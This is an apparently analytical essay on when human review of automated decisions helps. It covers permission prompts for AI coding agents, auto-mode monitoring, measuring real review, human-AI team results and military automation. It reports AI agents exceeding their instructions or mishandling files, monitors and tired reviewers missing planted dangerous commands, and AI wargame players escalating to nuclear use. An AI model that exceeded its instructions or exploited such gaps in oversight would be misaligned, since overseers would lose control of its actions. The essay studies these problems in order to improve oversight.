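Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful as they used agents more. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and sometimes skipped review entirely when a deadline was tight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem reinforces itself, because long use of automation erodes the skills and attention people need to oversee it.

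Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Ten minutes spent studying that request would not help unless the user also opened the script.

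Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt had no effect, because only its text had changed. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The number of earlier requests seems to have mattered, even though testers could take as long as they liked on each prompt.

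Auto mode, in which another AI model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage anything of their own. On the other hand, subtler dangers than the planted commands would probably be harder to catch. Auto mode did somewhat worse in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

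The published counts allow an estimate of how much a person would add to the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the planted commands. People refused only six of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, and requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

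Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that answering a prompt takes ten seconds. If nothing else checks the agent, users who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands spend about 20 hours answering prompts for each one they catch. That could be worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's database. If auto mode is already running, each additional catch takes about 490 hours, which may not be worth the effort.

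Reducing the number of prompts gives people more time for each one. A sandbox does this by confining the agent to an area where its commands can do little damage to anything outside, so it doesn't need to ask about most of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. A user who spent the same total time on approvals could then spend about six times as long on each remaining prompt. The benefit depends on the sandbox being set up correctly and on the user spending the saved time on the remaining prompts.

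### Telling real review from nominal review

An approval log can look the same whether reviewers study each case or click "yes" without reading. Three measurements help show which they are doing.

The easiest way to check whether reviewers are reading cases is to measure the time they spend. An organisation can work out the minimum time needed to read a case and count how many approvals took less. Many two-second approvals of a full page are good evidence that nobody is reading. Long times are weaker evidence that somebody is, since a reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else.

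Another is the override rate, the share of machine decisions that reviewers change. In the earlier notation, this is m·c + (1 − m)·w, so the share of errors caught, c, is at most the override rate divided by m. If the machine errs in 10% of cases and reviewers change 1% of its decisions, they catch at most a tenth of its errors, even if every change is right.

A low override rate may just mean that the machine is rarely wrong. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. A reviewer with a target such as "reject at least 5%" would then mostly reject safe commands. Interpreting the override rate requires an independent estimate of how often the machine is wrong.

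Planted errors measure c directly, as in Anthropic's test. They should resemble the machine's real mistakes and arrive without warning, and they mustn't take effect if the reviewer approves them. The test also needs some unusual but correct cases to measure w, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It has to be fairly large, too, because if reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is still about 8 percentage points either way.

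Testing one reviewer at a time can miss failures that occur between teams. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems separately instead of following an order through all of them. Citigroup could have tested the pop-up, the hard blocks and both monitoring teams by sending a fake oversized order through the whole chain and stopping it before it reached an exchange. Running the test on a day when one team was covering for another would have come closest to the conditions of 2 May.

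## How better automation moves the crossover point

When the machine improves, an organisation has to measure again how well its reviewers catch errors. Better automation leaves fewer errors to catch, and it can make people worse at catching them. Both effects tend to push the crossover point towards longer times, so a one-minute review that used to be worthwhile may now do harm. But automation can also help reviewers by warning them earlier, showing them the relevant facts and sending them only the cases where they are likely to be useful.

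### Fewer errors to correct

The imagined reviewer in the earlier worked example needed 70 seconds to match a machine that errs 10% of the time. If the machine errs only 5% of the time, the reviewer needs about 111 seconds, and if its error rate is below about 1.1%, there is no crossover point.

This assumes that the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones, but an upgrade may mostly remove trivial mistakes. If the error rate halves from 10% to 5% but the average remaining error is twice as harmful, the crossover moves only from 70 seconds to about 73.

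### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something that rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. Cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which rarity alone raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%.

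Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

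Caruso and colleagues report that rarity mainly makes people want more evidence before they say a target is there, and has less effect on their ability to recognise one. People therefore miss more targets when they are rare, but also raise fewer false alarms.

Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer's impressions of its right and wrong decisions follow two normal distributions whose averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. The table compares a reviewer who treats right and wrong decisions as equally likely with one who demands more evidence before judging a decision wrong, and so misses 35% of the errors.

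| | Neutral reviewer | Reviewer who demands more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 10 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Correct decisions overruled, out of 990 | 105 | 17 |
| Net benefit with equal stakes | −96 | −11 |
| Net benefit if a correction is worth 50 times the loss from a wrong override | +343 | +308 |

With equal stakes, the more cautious reviewer, who misses more errors, does much less harm. With very unequal stakes, as in cancer screening, the same caution reduces the benefit of oversight but doesn't make it harmful unless the review also has a drawback, such as delay.

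Rarity is more likely to move the crossover point to a longer decision time if it also makes people look less carefully. Caruso and colleagues describe one leading theory in which people searching for rare targets also give up sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. A reviewer who gives up early or is thinking about something else will gain little from an extra minute.

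The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays helped, so the evidence on slowing people down is mixed.

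In several cited experiments, the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their answers. Many overseers seldom learn whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how cautious they become.

### Loss of skill and awareness

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with two kinds of task, "to monitor" or "to take over" (quoted in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*). The irony is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then rely on those people for whatever the designers couldn't automate. Taking over from a failing machine may need more skill than the ordinary job, but the operator now gets less practice.

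Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested part of this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's awareness of the situation and made them perform worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation chose or carried out actions instead of only analysing information.

Reliable machines also give people little reason to check them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Somebody who operates such a system 2,000 hours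 a year for 40 years has less than a 1% chance of seeing it fail.

A machine doesn't have to be nearly perfect to have this effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The loss of effort was smaller in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where seeing the AI's predictions reduced participants' effort by about a tenth and had only a small effect on the quality of their judgement.

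A modest loss of skill can greatly increase the time an operator needs to match a machine's accuracy. In the earlier model of accumulating evidence, an operator deciding from scratch needed about 26 seconds to match a machine that errs 10% of the time. If lack of practice makes the operator's evidence 20% weaker, they need about 41 seconds.

### Errors that people share

An overseer is most useful when they have evidence that the machine lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. If both rely on the same misleading X-ray,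 the second opinion adds very little.

In practice, human and machine errors often overlap. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects results from seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (from a simulated AI in some studies) and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate the c/w ratio from the earlier formula, which compares how often clinicians changed the AI's wrong answers with how often they changed its right ones. The last column shows how many more correct diagnoses the clinician and AI made together than the AI alone would have.

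| Diagnosis | AI's error rate | Share of AI's errors the clinician also made alone | c/w | c/w needed with equal stakes | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 20% | 27% | 3.3 | 4.1 | −30 |
| Heart traces | 30% | 67% | 1.6 | 2.3 | −36 |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 22% | 7.7 | 3.5 | +104 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 17% | 43% | 3.0 | 5.0 | −56 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19% | 54% | 4.0 | 4.2 | −5 |
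| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 27% | 6.1 | 4.0 | +43 |
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 48% | 7.6 | 2.7 | +73 |

The clinicians improved on the AI's results in three studies and made them worse in four. The study of heart traces shows how much shared errors can matter. Its AI made the most mistakes, so the clinicians overseeing it had the lowest ratio to reach, but they had already made two-thirds of those mistakes themselves when working without it.

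Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which an AI's strength discourages people from correcting it. In all four studies where clinicians made the AI's results worse, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. But the studies involved different diseases and clinicians, so they can't show that improving one AI would make the same clinicians correct it less.

Amin and colleagues model what happens as an AI improves while the person stays the same. The person combines their own information with the AI's but wrongly treats the two as independent, so they count any shared evidence twice. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h the precision of the person's own information and a that of the AI's, where precision means one divided by the variance. Let λ be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person's average squared error with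 the AI's help is:

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The AI's error when it works alone is 1/(p + a). Setting the two errors equal gives the point at which the person becomes a burden. The table is calculated with p = h.

| Share of the AI's information that the person already has | The AI does best alone once its information exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 times the person's |
| 25% | 2.6 times the person's |
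| 45% | 1.5 times the person's |
| 60% | 1.2 times the person's |
| 75% or more | The person's |

In this model, once the AI is good enough, it does better alone unless people learn to use its advice better. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap between the AI and themselves would never make the result worse. The model also assumes that this overlap stays the same as the AI improves. In practice, it might shrink if the AI gained access to a new kind of record, and it would grow if the AI learned to read the doctor's own notes.

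### Teams compared with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared performance using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

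Human-AI teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The second figure compares the team with the AI alone, so it directly measures whether human involvement helped.

One of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

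| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that someone who knows birds well will recognise more of the AI's mistakes.

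The AI systems in this meta-analysis are now old, and most were not generative. The average loss may also have been shrinking, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. But an update the following year, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a loss again. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35).

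The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and removing outliers shrinks it to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly higher by luck. Both meta-analyses support the claim that a stronger machine makes people less useful, but neither estimates how the results change with the time available, so they can't give the crossover point in seconds.

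### Giving people a head start

Automation can give people more time by detecting problems sooner. The crossover point stays the same, but more decisions allow enough time for human review to be useful. If a reviewer needs 70 seconds and a better sensor raises the available time from 50 seconds to 90, the review becomes worthwhile.

A better summary moves the crossover point by strengthening the operator's evidence. In the accumulation model, doubling the strength of the evidence cuts the time the operator needs to match the machine's accuracy to a quarter. But improving the machine's error rate from 10% to 1% more than triples that time. To cancel this out, a new summary would have to make the operator's evidence about 1.8 times as strong. If the same machine writes the summary, it may not achieve this, because it can leave out the fact that the machine overlooked.

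Reliable confidence signals should help people decide where to spend their time, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence or an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it makes sense that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explanation.

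### Referring only some cases

A system can also use confidence signals to select which cases go to a person. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 50 of those errors are among its 500 lowest-confidence decisions. Its error rate is 1% overall but 10% among those 500.

The imagined reviewer could never reduce errors by reviewing the full set. At five minutes per decision, this would take 833 hours and leave about 22 more decisions wrong than the automation would alone. Reviewing only the 500 at the same pace would take 42 hours and leave about 40 fewer wrong, though the other 50 errors would go through unreviewed.

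These gains depend on the machine's confidence being lower when it is wrong, and on people being able to judge the low-confidence cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested such a design with an AI that estimated the probability that a statement was true. They calculated that the AI should decide alone when this probability was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should decide the rest.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
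|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything with AI predictions | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its predictions | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those nobody reviewed. Referral with predictions was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation. It was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and it took less than half as much human time. If the total time had been the same, people could have spent more than twice as long on each statement they received.

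Showing people the prediction on referred cases made almost no difference. Most of the benefit came from dividing up the work. *AutoAnalysis* also found that teams that divided the task tended to do better.

The human advantage may have come from better access to information, since participants could search the web and the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. Participants might add much less to a newer model with a search tool, and the best cut-offs would then change.

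### Letting people adjust the answer

Human involvement can also affect whether people use a machine. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which 292 students predicted other people's maths results. They could get an estimate from an algorithm or from another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the algorithm. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this share by 7 percentage points.

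Participants' adjustments made the algorithm's predictions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, and when they did, they tended to make smaller adjustments.

The extra uptake did not improve accuracy here, because the alternative was just as good as the machine. Where the machine is better, extra uptake could be worth some loss of accuracy from people's adjustments. Suppose a machine errs 10% of the time and people who refuse to use it err 20% of the time. If letting people adjust the machine's output raises uptake from 66% to 73%, total errors fall as long as the error rate among users stays below about 11%.

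### Whether people move to slower decisions

One prediction is that people will stop approving individual actions but remain useful in slower decisions, such as setting rules, approving plans and choosing when to use a machine. There is some precedent for this in air defence, where crews choose a firing mode before an attack, and in Claude Code, whose users reject far more plans than permission requests. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* also observes that automation has changed people's work instead of replacing it, often in ways designers didn't expect.

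These examples show that people still make slower decisions, but they don't show that people make them better than a machine would. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and still struggle to improve on their engines. Slower work can also be automated. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, choosing the rule for which cases to refer was a slow decision, and a calculation set the rule's cut-offs. The researchers chose what the calculation should maximise, and that choice depends partly on values, so greater accuracy can't fully settle it.

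The prediction is also hard to disprove. If people stop adding value to hour-long decisions, its supporters can point to decisions that take a month. A fair test would require choosing the decisions in advance.

To test whether better automation moves the human role toward slower decisions, a software company could randomly assign some of an AI agent's individual actions to a one-minute human review and some of its plans to a one-hour review, and let the rest go ahead unreviewed. It would repeat the experiment with each new model, using the same measure of success. If the role is moving that way, the one-minute review should stop helping first, while the one-hour review continues to help. The prediction would be wrong for this kind of work if both reviews stopped helping at about the same time, or if the one-hour review stopped helping first.

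Detecting a rise in the success rate of plans from 80% to 90% would take about 200 plans in each group. A company with many projects could run that test, but a government that revises its rules on autonomous weapons once a year could not. The slowest decisions will therefore be the hardest to test.

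## When a rival's speed sets the clock

A company can give its reviewers more time by hiring more people or checking fewer cases. A country facing a rival has less choice, because the time it has depends partly on how fast the rival can act.

Suppose two hostile fleets are within missile range of each other, and whichever fires first will probably destroy the other's launchers. A missile takes 30 seconds to arrive. If both fleets need 60 seconds of human approval before firing, an officer who sees the other fleet start preparing an attack has about 90 seconds to respond. If the other fleet automates its decision and needs only two seconds, the officer has 32 seconds, although nothing on the officer's own ship has changed.

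### A race to automate

A simple game can show the effect of this pressure. Two sides each choose whether to keep human approval or automate. If only one side automates, it gains s from being faster and its rival loses s. Each side that automates also adds a risk of accidents, such as firing at a ship that was only changing course, and this risk lowers both sides' payoffs by e. The table gives the payoffs for s = 3 and e = 1, with side A's first.

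| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A automates | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps approval, A raises its payoff from 0 to 2 by automating. If B automates, A raises its payoff from −4 to −2 by automating too. A therefore does better by automating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and get −2, when both would have got 0 by keeping approval, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

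In general, automating gains a side s − e whatever its rival does, so both sides will automate whenever s is greater than e. When both automate, their speed advantages cancel out but their accident risks add up, leaving each side with −2e.

The result changes if accidents are worse. With s = 3 and e = 4, a side that automates alone gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get by keeping approval, so both keep approval. But leaders act on their estimate of the accident risk, and serious accidents are too rare for that estimate to be reliable. If both sides think e is 1 when it is really 4, both will automate and get −8.

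The dilemma also depends on automation adding accidents. If machines made fewer mistakes than the people they replaced, e could be negative, and both sides would then gain from automating. Testing one side's machine wouldn't settle whether automation adds accidents, because some may come from two machines reacting to each other. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common worry about "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

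Repetition can help. Suppose the two sides face the same choice every year, and each keeps approval until the other automates, then automates for good. A side that automates first gains s − e once and loses 2e in every later year. If it values each year δ times as much as the one before, automating first doesn't pay when:

δ ≥ (s − e)/(s + e)

With s = 3 and e = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. This reasoning fails if the first fast attack could decide the war, because the loser would have no later rounds to retaliate in.

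Verification can help too. Suppose inspectors would catch a secret switch to automation with probability q before it gave any advantage, and the rival would then automate as well. Cheating is worth 2(1 − q) − 2q on average, which is negative when q is above 50%. Inspectors might struggle to catch even half of such switches in time. A Patriot crew, for example, can change its battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode, so an inspector who sees one mode in the morning learns little about which mode the crew will use that afternoon.

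### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two sides that both prefer peace can still fight because each fears that the other will strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether each side's fear could increase the other's. He imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

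In the version that appears in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives peace a value of 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Let P be the probability that the other side attacks for reasons of its own. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Attacking is the better choice when:

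P > 1 − h

If h is 0.5, a leader should attack only when the chance of being attacked is above 50%. If h is 0.9, the threshold is 10%. The leader prefers peace in both cases, since h is less than 1, but a higher h makes a first strike more valuable, so a lower chance of being attacked is enough to justify one.

Schelling found that, between two calculating players who know these probabilities, fear of the other's fear makes no difference. If either side has enough reason to attack from the start, both attack; otherwise, neither does. His explanation for a spiral of fear depends on imperfect warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or vice versa.

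A side that becomes more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to retaliate after a false alarm, such as one caused by a seagull. The other side sees that the risk of a mistaken attack has grown and accepts weaker evidence too.

How strongly each side reacts to the other determines whether the risk of a mistaken attack levels off. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 2%. If the share is nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 10%. If each side's chance includes all of the other's, the risk keeps growing.

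Schelling concludes that a country can gain by making its own surprise attacks less likely to work, if its rival can see this. Suppose h is 0.9 and each side thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will attack. That is above the 10% threshold, so both attack. If surprise succeeds only 80% of the time, an attack on a side that is waiting is worth 0.72 instead of 0.9, the threshold rises to 28%, and both wait. A country might even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one should buy the other's padlock if the other can't afford it.

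Arms control of this kind doesn't require trust or goodwill. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argues that a country can cooperate with its enemies to guard against surprise attack as part of its military policy.

### Giving up discretion to make a threat believable

Schelling also argued that losing the freedom to choose can be an advantage. In a standard illustration, two drivers are heading straight for each other. If one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

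Handing a decision to a machine could work the same way. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes an imaginary Cuban missile crisis devised by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who criticised the loop terms. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba carry autonomous weapons that fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If the Soviet leaders know this, they know that crossing would start a war.

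Suppose getting a ship through is worth 10 to the Soviet Union and coming under fire costs it 20. Sending the ship makes sense if the chance of being fired on is less than one in three. An American captain who would rather avoid a war might fire only 20% of the time, so the Soviet Union would send the ship, but it would not if it faced a machine that always fires.

The Soviet leaders have to believe the threat, however, and Horowitz expects this to be the main difficulty, because software is easy to lie about. On the numbers above, they would need to think there was at least a one-in-six chance that the ships were really automatic, and a higher chance if the cargo were more valuable. Automation also prevents the captain from sparing a ship that drifted over the line with a broken engine.

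In the earlier formula, the value of oversight came from individual decisions. Here a person's power to hold fire can do harm even if they would use it correctly every time, because the rival expects them to use it. No one could find that harm in a log of overrides, since the log would cover only what happened after the rival had decided to send the ship.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand in the West. By most accounts, if the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter anyone. But it may have given Soviet leaders less reason to answer a doubtful alarm within minutes, because they knew that retaliation would happen even if they died.

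### Wargames with machines

Nobody has fought a war between two highly automated militaries, so researchers have tried to learn from wargames. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND ran one in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems.

An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves in the wargame. Japan and the United States held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When that failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. It sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing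 the first deaths, and China attacked their fleets with missiles.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people face the danger. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, but this left the initiative to China. In the automation game, s is the disadvantage of being slower than a rival, and it includes this loss of initiative.

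This was one exploratory game, and other players might have behaved differently. It also had no matching game without autonomous systems for comparison. Much of the escalation seems to have had causes other than speed. The American players didn't understand what the single destroyer was for, and they would have been just as confused if an AI had taken a week to propose the same blockade. China may also have thought that sinking unmanned craft carried little risk.

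The game offers a small test of commitment by delegation. RAND reports that players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. When Japan and the United States did this during their exercise, China watched and later escalated anyway.

More recent games have used AI models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly resembled the experts but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose.

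Other researchers have found AI players very willing to escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite work by Kenneth Payne in which 95% of simulations involved tactical nuclear weapons. In their games, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war when the AI players set their own goals, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

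They ran each version only a few times, and their games also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered. If the goal mattered most, an AI adviser's caution in one crisis would be of little use in predicting its advice after a leader had told it to win.

AI can also influence the people it advises even when they have plenty of time. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College in which a team asked an AI system for a plan and got one that ignored limits on resources. The team noticed this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

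A more direct test of time pressure would put many teams through the same crisis, giving some teams two minutes for each decision and others twenty. Half the teams at each speed would have an AI adviser.

### Minutes to judge a nuclear alarm

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, while one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15. A president who wants to launch American missiles before the attack destroys them has much less time than this to decide. The table shows a rough, illustrative breakdown of that time.

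| Step | Missile from a silo | Missile from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detecting the launch and assessing it | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Left for the decision | 9 minutes | None |

Air defence allows only seconds for a decision. Nine minutes is enough time to telephone a radar station, but very little time to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

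The deadline applies only to missiles that the attack would destroy. A country whose submarines would survive can wait for the first explosions, or much longer, and still retaliate. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for forces that needn't go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever the warning lights flash. The available time therefore depends partly on which weapons a country chooses to build and how it plans to use them.

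American warning systems raised several serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command and other headquarters showed a large Soviet attack. Training data simulating an attack had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him on board.

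On 3 June 1980, displays showed missiles approaching in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had detected nothing. The same false alarm recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a faulty computer chip that was putting 2s into messages where there should have been 0s.

Robert Gates, who later became US defence secretary, writes in a memoir that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. The aide then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about a minute from telephoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no attack. The date of the incident is uncertain, but the repeated 2s in the aide's figures are consistent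 with the faulty chip.

The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as the flames of missile launches.

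Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report it to his superiors, who might have passed it on to the leadership. They could still have doubted a report of an attack, but would have had less time to check it. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* describes him as choosing whether to authorise retaliation.

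Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars had also not confirmed the launches, though this was weak evidence at first because the missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. He later said he had been only about half sure.

### What a person can add to an alarm

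Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, explains why Petrov was right to doubt the alarm. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack, or about one every 270 years. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one, or about once every three years. The probability that an alarm is real is:

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

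That is about 1%. The system is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

Further evidence can reduce this figure. Suppose a false alarm is 50 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles. Seeing just five then cuts the chance of a real attack from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. If the missiles should by now be in view of radars that miss 5% of attacks, and the radars show nothing, the chance falls back to about 1 in 100,000, where it started. The radar evidence takes several minutes to arrive, so someone who has to decide sooner must do without it.

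The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

An officer who thinks war is likely can therefore take the same alarm as strong evidence of an attack. Relations between the two countries were very tense in the autumn of 1983, so the 1% figure understates how hard that case was.

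Even a 91% chance of a real attack may not justify launching. If launching on a false alarm is 100 times as bad as failing to launch before a real attack, a leader should launch only when the odds that the attack is real are better than 100 to 1, or about 99%. For a country that could still retaliate after an attack, the ratio could reasonably be much higher than 100.

An obvious reply is that none of this needs a person. Programmers could give a machine the same prior probability, and it would calculate the same 1%. It could also allow for the size of the attack and the silence of the radars, faster than a person and without panicking. The Soviet satellite system reported missiles with high confidence because its designers hadn't included these considerations, and better designers could include them.

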